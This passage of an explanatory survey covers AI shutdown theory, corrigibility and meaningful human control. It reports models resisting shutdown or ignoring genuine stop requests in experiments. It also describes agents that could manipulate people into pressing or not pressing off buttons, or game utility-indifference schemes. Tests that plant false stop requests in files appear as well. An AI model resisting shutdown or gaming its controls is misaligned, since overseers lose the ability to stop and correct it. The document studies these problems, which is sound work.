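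A system is sometimes right to bypass the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an automated car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the toddler switch it off. They also warn that a system much less certain than the evidence warrants becomes ineffective. Asking the person carries no penalty in the game, but in practice it takes time. If the delay reduced the payoff by 5 in the numerical example, waiting for a perfect judge would be worth only 1, less than acting.

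### When the system has the wrong model

The result assumes that the system's uncertainty covers the things it could be wrong about. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen when it does not. In the example, an action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. A safer alternative is always worth 1.

In one system out of ten, a programming error has turned the minus into a plus. The faulty system calculates that the action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing the person tells it about θ can change its choice, and it ignores an instruction to shut down for the same reason. In 5% of cases, the system is faulty and θ is 1. Each of these cases reduces the result by 50, which lowers the average by 2.5, more than the 2 that the person can gain at best.

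Forcing the system to obey the shutdown command makes the average positive again, at 0.9. But the benefit disappears if the system can avoid the situations in which the command works. Carey argues that shutdown should depend on something like one small, verified component being free of errors, rather than a whole model of human values. This favours stops enforced outside the AI model, as long as the model cannot get around them.

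### When each side knows something the other does not

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

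| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user does best by refusing on version 1.0 and approving on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and waiting only with modern code, which gives (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So even when the user is perfectly rational and shares the assistant's goal, the assistant sometimes does best by acting without asking.

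If the assistant told the user which code it has, the user could run only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, it can leave every decision to the user. But in some of their examples, giving the user more information or allowing limited communication makes the assistant defer less often. Better approval prompts therefore improve joint decisions, but they do not always strengthen the assistant's incentive to ask.

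### Doubts about the theory of choice

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers a digital assistant that may book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. It believes that the booking's value to Alice lies anywhere between −10 and 90 with equal probability. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so asking gains only half a point. If the assistant has a probability ε of getting a misleading answer, because Alice mumbles or is not honest about what she wants, asking is worth

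40.5 − 41ε.

This falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

Neth also distinguishes deferring to people from learning from them. With ε at 2%, being bound by Alice's answer is worth slightly less than 40 to the assistant. Hearing her answer and being free to ignore it is worth exactly 40, because the assistant would book the hotel whatever she said. A system may therefore have good reason to listen to people without having any reason to obey them.

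The assumption that more information can't hurt holds for a system that maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability, but it is open to doubt for other systems. A system that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may do better, by its own standard, by avoiding evidence that could mislead it. Exact updating also takes too much computation for most realistic problems.

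Defenders of the game can reply that a system should not defer when the person is probably wrong, as with the toddler. Neth accepts this where the system's initial beliefs are reasonable, but points out that specifying the right beliefs about human preferences is presumably as hard as specifying the right goal. This is Neth's most damaging point, because the system was made uncertain so that designers would not have to get the goal right. It defeats the guarantee more than the general idea, though, since uncertainty still gives a system a reason to wait in many cases where it would otherwise have none.

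### Learning from interruptions

A system can also learn to avoid interruptions without calculating the value of an off switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a warehouse robot that learns from rewards by trial and error. It gets 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then the operator has to switch the robot off and carry it indoors, so it gets nothing. Ignoring the time each trip takes, the robot gets 0.5 on average for going outside, which is less than it gets for sorting. It therefore learns to stay inside, although the operator wanted it to fetch boxes whenever it could.

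Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep a running estimate of how valuable each action is in each situation. After every step they update it as follows:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × value of the next action).

Here α sets how fast the robot learns, and γ sets how much weight it gives to later rewards. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, whether or not the robot takes it, while Sarsa uses the value of the next action the robot actually takes.

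Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as an action imposed on the robot, not as an event in its surroundings. When the operator switches the robot off in the rain, Q-learning updates its estimate of the value of going outside using the best next action, which is still to carry a box, so the estimate stays high. Sarsa uses the switch-off instead, so its estimate falls. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by updating Sarsa with an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the operator imposed. With that change, both methods learn in the long run to act as if no further interruption would ever come, a property they call safe interruptibility.

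The proof requires the button to fail sometimes during learning, because if an interruption always succeeded, the robot might never explore what lies beyond it. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, a press fails at step t with probability c/log t, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, a press at step one million would still fail about 7% of the time. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but slows exploration. Such failures may be tolerable when a robot is sorting boxes, but not when the button is an emergency stop.

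Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether every learning method can have this property. They are unsure about policy-search methods, which include methods developers commonly use to train language models. Their result does not cover a stop announced in advance, where the robot should prepare by, for example, putting down what it is carrying.

### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues call a system "corrigible" if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. Such a system tolerates or helps with shutdown and modification, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it and any new systems it builds.

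"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) uses shutdown as a small test case. The agent should shut down when someone presses a button, and it should have no incentive to prevent or cause the press. Any agents it creates should obey the button too. Until the button is pressed, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

A simple approach is to reward the agent for shutting down once someone has pressed the button, but the size of the reward is hard to get right. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 10 for finishing its task. If shutting down is worth 3, it has reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button. If shutting down is worth 15, it has reason to get someone to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. A reward of 10 removes both incentives, but only until the reward the agent expects from its task changes.

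Utility indifference, a technique proposed by Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the reward continually. It adds to the value of shutdown

(expected value of the task if nobody presses the button) − (expected value of shutdown if somebody does).

The agent then expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues show that this removes its incentive to give up utility to make a press more or less likely, but leaves two faults.

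First, the agent will not make even the smallest sacrifice to ensure that other machines shut down when the button is pressed. If it writes software for construction machinery, it has no reason to spend even a minute on a shutdown function.

The second fault is that the agent can raise its expected value by tying the button to bad outcomes. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected value is 5 if it only watches the toss. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value given that nobody presses it rises to 10. The adjustment gives the agent the same amount after a press, so the agent calculates that the arm raises its expected value from 5 to 10, even though the coin is as likely to land tails as before.

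### The shutdown problem since then

Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. One condition is that the agent cares about tampering with the button only for its consequences. Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out the request to stop. A dog may prefer to eat what it has found on the pavement, yet drop it when told to. For an agent, an urgent request is also evidence that carrying on would be harmful. This reply works if the agent gives weight to people's wishes and interprets the request correctly. Carey and Neth question these assumptions.

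Some researchers have tried to directly remove an agent's preference for staying on. Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between courses of events of the same length. It tries to do well in both short and long runs, but does not prefer one to the other. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way in simple grid worlds, where the agents collected coins and could press a button to delay shutdown. The agents did nearly as well as possible for each length of run, and chose between the lengths almost at random.

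Thorstad objects that choosing at random between a short and a long run can greatly reduce what the agent earns. If the short run yields one coin and the long run 100, an agent that picks each half the time gets 50.5 on average instead of 100. However, this loss arises only when the agent can affect how long it runs, and many designers would rather it couldn't. The agent also still delays its shutdown half the time when it loses nothing by doing so.

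*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method for changing a system's goal. The method can be applied to any goal and meets all of Soares and colleagues' requirements except the one about new agents, which an extension addresses. Unlike the off-switch game, it does not require a system that already aims at what people want.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes the opposite, making shutdown the system's final goal. If such a system escaped human control, it would switch itself off, which would also warn people that it had become dangerously capable. As with the reward of 15, a system that cannot reach its own shutdown button may threaten or manipulate people into pressing it. The paper treats this problem as manageable.

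### A motive or conflicting instructions

In tests, some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown. Researchers disagree about whether this shows a motive to keep running or only a conflict between instructions to finish a task and instructions to allow shutdown.

Thorstad summarises a widely discussed experiment by Schlatter and colleagues (2026). The three most capable models resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they had no instruction to allow it. With that instruction, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, clearer instructions about how to comply eliminated the resistance in three leading models.

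Conflicting instructions explain most of the results better than a strong, general motive to survive, which is hard to reconcile with such a large effect of wording. The 72% is still a warning, because an operator in a hurry may not word a stop command perfectly. The distinction between conflicting instructions and a survival motive also matters less than it seems for the theory above, in which a system resists shutdown because it is trying to finish its task.

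Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted stop requests into recordings of software tasks and gave seven models a way to verify that each request came from the operator, by checking its digital signature. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply with 0.8% to 3.6% of requests, depending on the set of tasks. In one set of real developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt about the sender cannot explain those failures.

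The models' stated reasons varied. On the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, the model wrote that the request looked suspicious in 39% of failures and that the task came first in 22%. On another set, it gave no reason in about half of failures. Some failures look like misunderstandings. Kimi K3, warned that its budget was nearly used up and ordered to stop, wrote that it needed to apply the fix quickly. In 18.5% of failures in the developer sessions, the model agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone. Biyani and colleagues caution that stated reasons do not establish a model's underlying motivation.

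They also tested what happens without signatures, and planted false stop requests in files and query results that the models read during their work. For four of the models on Terminal-Bench 2, the results were:

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without | Stopped on a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
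| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |

Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine unsigned requests but almost never stopped for a false one, while Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed both. An unsigned request is an unreliable signal, and a model that ignores it may be guarding against an attacker. With the signature check, Fable 5 complied every time.

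## Meaningful control: authority, responsibility and the law

A person can have little real control over a system even when it follows every command. Suppose a bank's software recommends granting or refusing each loan, and a clerk has to approve 300 recommendations a day. No decision takes effect until the clerk clicks, so the bank has a human in the loop. But in a seven-hour day the clerk has only 84 seconds for each application, and the screen shows little besides a risk score.

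The clerk lacks what is usually called "meaningful human control". Liu and Xu recount that the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapons, and that by 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. When Liu and Xu wrote in 2025, the term still had no agreed definition and no place in international humanitarian law. The United States has criticised it as subjective and vague.

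### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer a definition based on a philosophical theory of responsibility. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone in the grip of a phobia fails the first test, and someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the people and the machine as one decision process and arrive at two conditions:

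- **Tracking:** The system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If those reasons or facts were different, it would behave differently.
- **Tracing:** At least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand what it can do, and also that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

A good record does not prove that a system meets the tracking condition. One image classifier appeared to tell wolves from huskies without error, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

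Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Writers on autonomous weapons disagree about whether such approval is necessary. Some, such as Peter Asaro, hold that an operator must decide on every attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda argues that commanders keep enough control if they follow proper targeting procedures when they decide to deploy a weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can control something from a distance, but doubt that commanders currently know enough to do so. Before deploying an autonomous drone, a general would have to judge, among other things, its accuracy, whether an enemy could tamper with its software and whether staff could deactivate it immediately.

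Control in this sense doesn't make a system good. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war but uses it for an unlawful attack meets both conditions, and is culpable because they are in control.

### The clerk's 84 seconds

The bank could test for tracking by altering some applications. It might add a note that a missed payment was the bank's own mistake, which should make a difference, or change how recently the applicant moved house, which should not. If the software ignores the note and penalises the move, the final decision will be right only if the clerk notices. (The next section reviews how often people do.)

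The relevant reasons can come from sources other than the clerk. If the software correctly applied the bank's lending policy and the law, the system would meet the tracking condition even if the clerk approved everything unread and so added nothing to control.

The tracing condition is harder to satisfy. The clerk knows who is officially accountable for the decision but not how the software calculates the score. The developer knows the software's weaknesses but may assume that the bank's staff will catch its mistakes. If nobody has both kinds of understanding, there is a responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it.

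The bank could close the gap by having a credit manager study the test results, set the workload and answer for the outcome. The system as a whole might then be under meaningful human control, since the theory's test is whether some person is in control. That may satisfy a loan applicant, but it does little for the clerk, who would have no more control than before.

The clerk may still bear some responsibility. Drunk drivers are responsible for a crash they could no longer prevent, because they chose to drink and drive. Similarly, van den Hoven argues that pilots should check beforehand whether their aircraft's systems will let them do their duty. A clerk who realises in the first week that 84 seconds is too short should therefore say so. If the manager keeps the quota at 300 anyway, the manager is mainly responsible for the resulting mistakes.

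The phrase "in a position to understand" weakens the tracing condition. A manager who has the test results but hasn't read them is still in a position to understand them, so a company could formally meet the condition by appointing such a manager. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want people who are capable of preventing harm and motivated to do so, but an outsider would find those qualities much harder to verify.

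### The moral crumple zone

When a system fails, the public often blames the person nearest to it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An operator who had limited control over the technology absorbs the blame for its failure, and this protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and the reactor lost cooling water, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators used another reading, which was misleading. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

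Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew responded wrongly. Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. Elish points out that under American certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. A bad handover then cannot count as a fault in the autopilot, which leaves only the pilot to blame.

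Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 massively overdosed patients in six known accidents, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and by the time the accidents became public, about two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the software.

Soon after Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, the local police chief said the company was probably not at fault. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The operator was only partly a moral crumple zone, because watching the road would probably have helped. But Uber chose to rely on one person's attention and to delay emergency braking, and the operator's guilt does not reduce the company's responsibility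 for those choices.

Elish mainly studied how the press and the public perceived a few well-known accidents, so the cases do not show how often courts blame the wrong person. They do show that it helps to ask whether a competent replacement in the same position would probably have made the same mistake. If so, the cause lies mostly elsewhere.

The clerk could easily fail an audit for this reason. If 1% of the software's recommendations are wrong, that makes three a day, or 660 in a year of 220 working days. A clerk who catches half of them, which would be impressive at this pace, still signs 330 wrong decisions a year, and each would look like the clerk's own error in the bank's files.

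### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including those that assess whether a person is creditworthy. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that provides such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to this task must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

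- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a way that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The provider can build the necessary oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to implement. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In the example, these duties fall on the software company and the bank, and neither article places any on the clerk.

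The clerk would benefit from a usable override and a better explanation of the score. But Article 14 does not limit how many cases one person may handle, although a regulator could argue that nobody can "effectively" oversee 300 a day. Its rule on automation bias is particularly weak because it requires only that the clerk can remain aware of the problem, which does not give the clerk more than 84 seconds per case.

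The law is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police work, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could deprive someone of their freedom.

Many of the systems described in earlier sections fall outside Article 14. The Act does not classify fraud detection as high-risk, and an agent that pays suppliers or edits code generally isn't high-risk either. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

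Article 14 does not apply to anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed its start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities responsible. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

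Systems already on the market before these dates get a further exemption. If a software company sells the first copy of a loan system to a bank in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to other banks without meeting Article 14 until the design changes significantly. The amendment also weakened companies' duty, already in force, to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Companies now only have to take measures that support their staff's learning.

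Much now depends on the standards, because a provider that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. The standard on human oversight is still a draft. According to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body, the draft's contents list includes the time a person has to react, overload, tests for automation bias, and cases where nobody could intervene in real time. These topics are much closer to the clerk's problem than the article itself is. The public could comment on the draft until 7 October 2026, according to DIN. In late November, the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission for more transparency in how such standards are developed (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

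### The American rule on weapons

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgment by deciding to activate a weapon in a particular area for a particular time, much as Roorda proposes, so a person does not have to approve each shot. The weapon must then keep to the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request further input from the operator.

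US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development starts and again before the military fields them. It exempts some human-supervised defensive systems, such as anti-missile batteries that protect a base or a ship.

| | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | High-risk civilian systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | The US military's autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
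| Designers must | Make the system's limits understandable and provide ways to override and stop it | Test it under realistic conditions, limit the effects of failures, and make its status and controls clear to trained operators |
| Users must | Assign competent people with training, authority and support | Use it with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement |
| Leaves open | How much time a person needs for each case | How much judgment is "appropriate" |

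The directive imposes duties on commanders and operators personally, while the EU articles impose them on organisations. It is an internal policy, so the department can change it without new legislation. It applies only to weapons. A program that only recommends targets for people to choose from is not an autonomous weapon under the directive's definition, however much those people rely on it.

### Whose system, and whose control

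The Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of TR 24028 starts its discussion of controllability with the question of who is offered what control over whose AI systems. At least four parties have some control over the loan software. The developer can retrain the model or withdraw it. The bank can change the threshold for refusals, hire a second clerk or stop using the software. The clerk can change one decision at a time, and a regulator can order changes, though usually after the harm has occurred.

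These powers can conflict. If the developer updates the model overnight, the bank's test results may no longer apply to the system the clerk uses in the morning. The bank might want to freeze the version it has tested, but then the developer could not quickly repair a dangerous fault, and the clerk would have to keep using the faulty version until the bank agreed to an update.

Anthropic and the Pentagon are in a much larger dispute of this kind. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. On 13 October,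 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026). In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel supply chain risk designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

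The government has strong arguments for its position. An army that depends on a model during an operation cannot risk having its supplier change or restrict it. There is also a democratic argument that an elected government, not a company, should decide which lawful weapons a country uses.

On the other side, a developer may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and openly stating which uses it will not support is very different from secretly sabotaging a product. The security argument is also so broad that it could apply to any supplier, because every developer influences its models by training them. The government could answer that the risk is greater with a supplier that has already tried to limit the government's use of the product.

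A developer can influence how a government uses its model by restricting uses in a contract, shaping the model's behaviour in training, or changing or cutting off the model once it is in use. The government could largely prevent changes and cut-offs by running a fixed copy on its own computers. That copy would still have any behaviour the developer had trained into it, which the government would have to test for.

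Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons a system should track, so tracking and tracing do not settle the dispute. But tracing does reveal a problem with excluding the developer. The people who best understand the model's limits would have no part in decisions about its use, while those responsible for its use might not know those limits. Giving the developer a veto is one remedy, though it would let people whom voters cannot remove make some military decisions. Requiring the developer to disclose test results and known weaknesses would address the same problem without a veto.

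### The school in Minab

These questions arose in practice in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven, a military AI system built by Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children.

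The causes are still disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, September 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, June 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*).

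A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, almost exactly the clerk's pace. Reviewers may have had longer than that for the school, because many people can review targets at the same time. Fifty teams working around the clock would have had 72 minutes for each target. Planners may also have prepared many of the targets before the war. Calculating how much time reviewers had for the school would require knowing how many people reviewed the targets and when.

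Even a long review may not have prevented the strike. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate tracking with a military system that must establish whether children are present at a target and report it if they are. If the intelligence on Minab was out of date, as press reports allege, the system used for the strike failed this test, because the children's presence made no difference to what it showed. Someone deciding from the same outdated information could have considered it carefully and still approved the strike.

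Amodei's statement may therefore be true without showing that anyone had meaningful control. Palantir's may also be true, since software can display old intelligence exactly as designed. But a system that doesn't make the age of that intelligence obvious to the person using it is badly designed for the decision it supports, even if its code has no errors.

If, as alleged, a superior ignored a warning from someone who knew the building was a school, there would be no responsibility gap. The superior could have prevented the strike and would be to blame, and blaming AI would protect that person. If no warning reached the officer who approved the target, blaming that officer alone could create a moral crumple zone.

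The Pentagon's records could show which of these happened. The most useful records would be the target file as the approving officer saw it, including the date of the images, and a log of any warnings and who received them.

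## The argument that a human operator makes an AI system safe

An officer's approval of a target, or a clerk's approval of a loan, adds safety only if that person would have stopped a mistake. People who call a system safe because someone supervises it rely on six premises about what happens when something goes wrong:

1. The operator notices the problem.
2. The operator understands it well enough to choose a response.
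3. There is enough time to respond.
4. The operator is willing and allowed to act.
5. The system obeys.
6. The intervention improves the outcome.

Some of these conditions can fail no matter how capable the operator is. A car may reach an obstacle before its driver is ready to take over, and someone supervising 50 systems may be busy with one when another needs attention. A clerk's quota may leave no time for refusals, and a system that pursues a goal may have reason to resist being stopped. Noticing a problem, understanding it and improving the outcome depend more on the operator's ability, and designers often take them for granted.

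### How the chances multiply

Suppose a payment agent is about to send €40,000 to a fraudster. If each step has a 90% chance of success once the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance that the bookkeeper prevents the loss is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.53.

Almost half of such payments would go out, even though each step looks fairly reliable. Stopping 90% of them would require each step to succeed about 98.3% of the time.

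The overall chance of success can't be higher than that of the weakest step. If the bookkeeper notices only one bad payment in five and the other five steps each succeed 99% of the time, the overall chance is 19%. Doubling the chance of noticing would double that figure, while a perfect stop button would barely change it.

A 53% chance still makes the bookkeeper worth having, since without one every fraudulent payment would go out. But a firm that dropped its other precautions because it had a bookkeeper could easily end up worse off.

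### When the steps are not independent

The multiplication is correct only if each figure is the step's success rate in cases where all the earlier steps succeeded. Often people know only each step's overall success rate. If six steps each succeed in 90% of cases, all six could succeed in anywhere from 40% to 90% of cases. The share is 40% if each step fails in a different tenth of the cases, and 90% if they all fail in the same tenth.

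Fatigue makes failures coincide. Suppose the bookkeeper is alert half the time, with a 99% chance at each step, and tired the other half, with an 81% chance. The average is still 90% per step, but the overall chance is

0.5 × 0.99⁶ + 0.5 × 0.81⁶ ≈ 0.61.

This is better than 0.53, but more than nine in ten of the failures happen when the bookkeeper is tired. If fraudsters send their invoices at the end of the month, when the bookkeeper is busiest, the relevant figure is closer to 0.81⁶, or 28%.

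One weakness can also cause another over time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which agents act faster than people can review. Reviewers come to trust the output too much and stop maintaining their own understanding of the task. With repeated requests, they check less carefully until they approve by reflex, and eventually they may lose the skills they need to review. This can happen long before a harmful action gets through, so a lack of incidents is poor evidence that the reviewers are still effective.

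The most dangerous link between a fault and the operator is one where the fault also keeps the operator from noticing it. For example, if the agent and the bookkeeper's screen both take account numbers from the same corrupted file, the corruption causes a bad payment and hides it from the bookkeeper.

### Noticing rare events

Bainbridge cites vigilance studies going back to 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. She concludes that nobody can monitor a system for unlikely faults just by looking at it. Having operators write down readings at intervals does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

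Complacency makes this worse the longer a system works well. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. A payment agent might work around a damaged supplier list by searching old emails for account numbers. The bookkeeper would see only successful payments until the agent took an account number from a fraudster's email. Bainbridge therefore wants automatic systems to fail obviously.

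An alarm can do the watching instead, as Bainbridge also recommends. It doesn't get bored, and it can make a subtle change easy to notice. But when bad events are rare, most of its alerts can be false. Suppose an alarm flags 95% of bad payments and 2% of good ones, and one payment in a thousand is bad. Among 100,000 payments, it flags 95 bad ones and 1,998 good ones, or about 21 false alarms for every real one.

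This is still a great improvement. A bookkeeper with 200 payments a day would have about four a day to examine, with roughly one real problem among them each working week. Whether the first premise holds then depends largely on the alarm, which detects only the kinds of problem its designers anticipated. Someone also has to notice when the alarm has stopped working.

Another remedy, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend, is to plant known errors and see whether the operator catches them. They suggest a break, a change of task or retraining for people who miss too many. A firm that receives one bad payment a week would need 40 weeks to see how its bookkeeper handles 40 of them. If it planted two errors a day, it would need four weeks. If the bookkeeper caught 30 of the 40, the estimated catch rate would be 75%, with a statistical range of about 60% to 86%.

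The planted errors also make bad payments 11 times as common, so the bookkeeper may be more alert than during an ordinary month. Bainbridge warns against artificially raising the rate of computer failures, because operators will then stop trusting the system. Telling the bookkeeper that some errors are planted should reduce this problem, but the bookkeeper may then start looking for signs of a test instead of signs of fraud.

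### Understanding what has gone wrong

Operators who notice a fault may no longer know what to do about it. In the plants Bainbridge discusses, experienced operators could move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while inexperienced ones overshot and made it swing back and forth. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may now perform like an inexperienced operator. Yet operators usually take over when something is wrong with the process, which requires more skill than usual.

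Operators' knowledge also fades, and some of it has to be current. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this. Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants were relying on people who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

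Her most serious objection is that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then has the operator judge whether those decisions are right. She calls this an impossible task.

A person can sometimes supervise a system that outperforms them, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A bookkeeper who couldn't schedule 200 payments as well as the agent does can still compare an account number with the one on the supplier's contract. The objection that people can't supervise such systems is strongest where no such comparison exists. Nobody can look up whether a loan applicant will repay, so a clerk who disagrees with the software has little to go on except their own judgement, which may be worse than the software's.

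Even when evidence of a defect is available, people may not look for it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people overseeing AI agents on coding tasks. They ran tests and inspected the output, but did not produce the one piece of evidence needed to expose a silent defect, and sometimes they misread what they had. Their confidence was about the same for every task, although the share of defects they found varied substantially. An employer therefore can't identify badly reviewed work by asking reviewers how sure they are.

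### Do people lose skills when AI helps them?

The clearest measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Software can mark suspicious growths on the screen as the doctor works. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. After that, doctors at the centres did some examinations with the software and some without. The study looked only at examinations done without AI, and compared those from the three months before the software was introduced with those from the three months after.

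| | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Share in which the doctor found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |

An adenoma is a growth that can develop into cancer. The 19 doctors were hardly beginners, as each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was not a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI, so something else may explain the fall. For example, the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The patients also differed between the two periods, but not every difference would explain the fall. There were more men in the second period, and doctors generally find more adenomas in men. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in this study.

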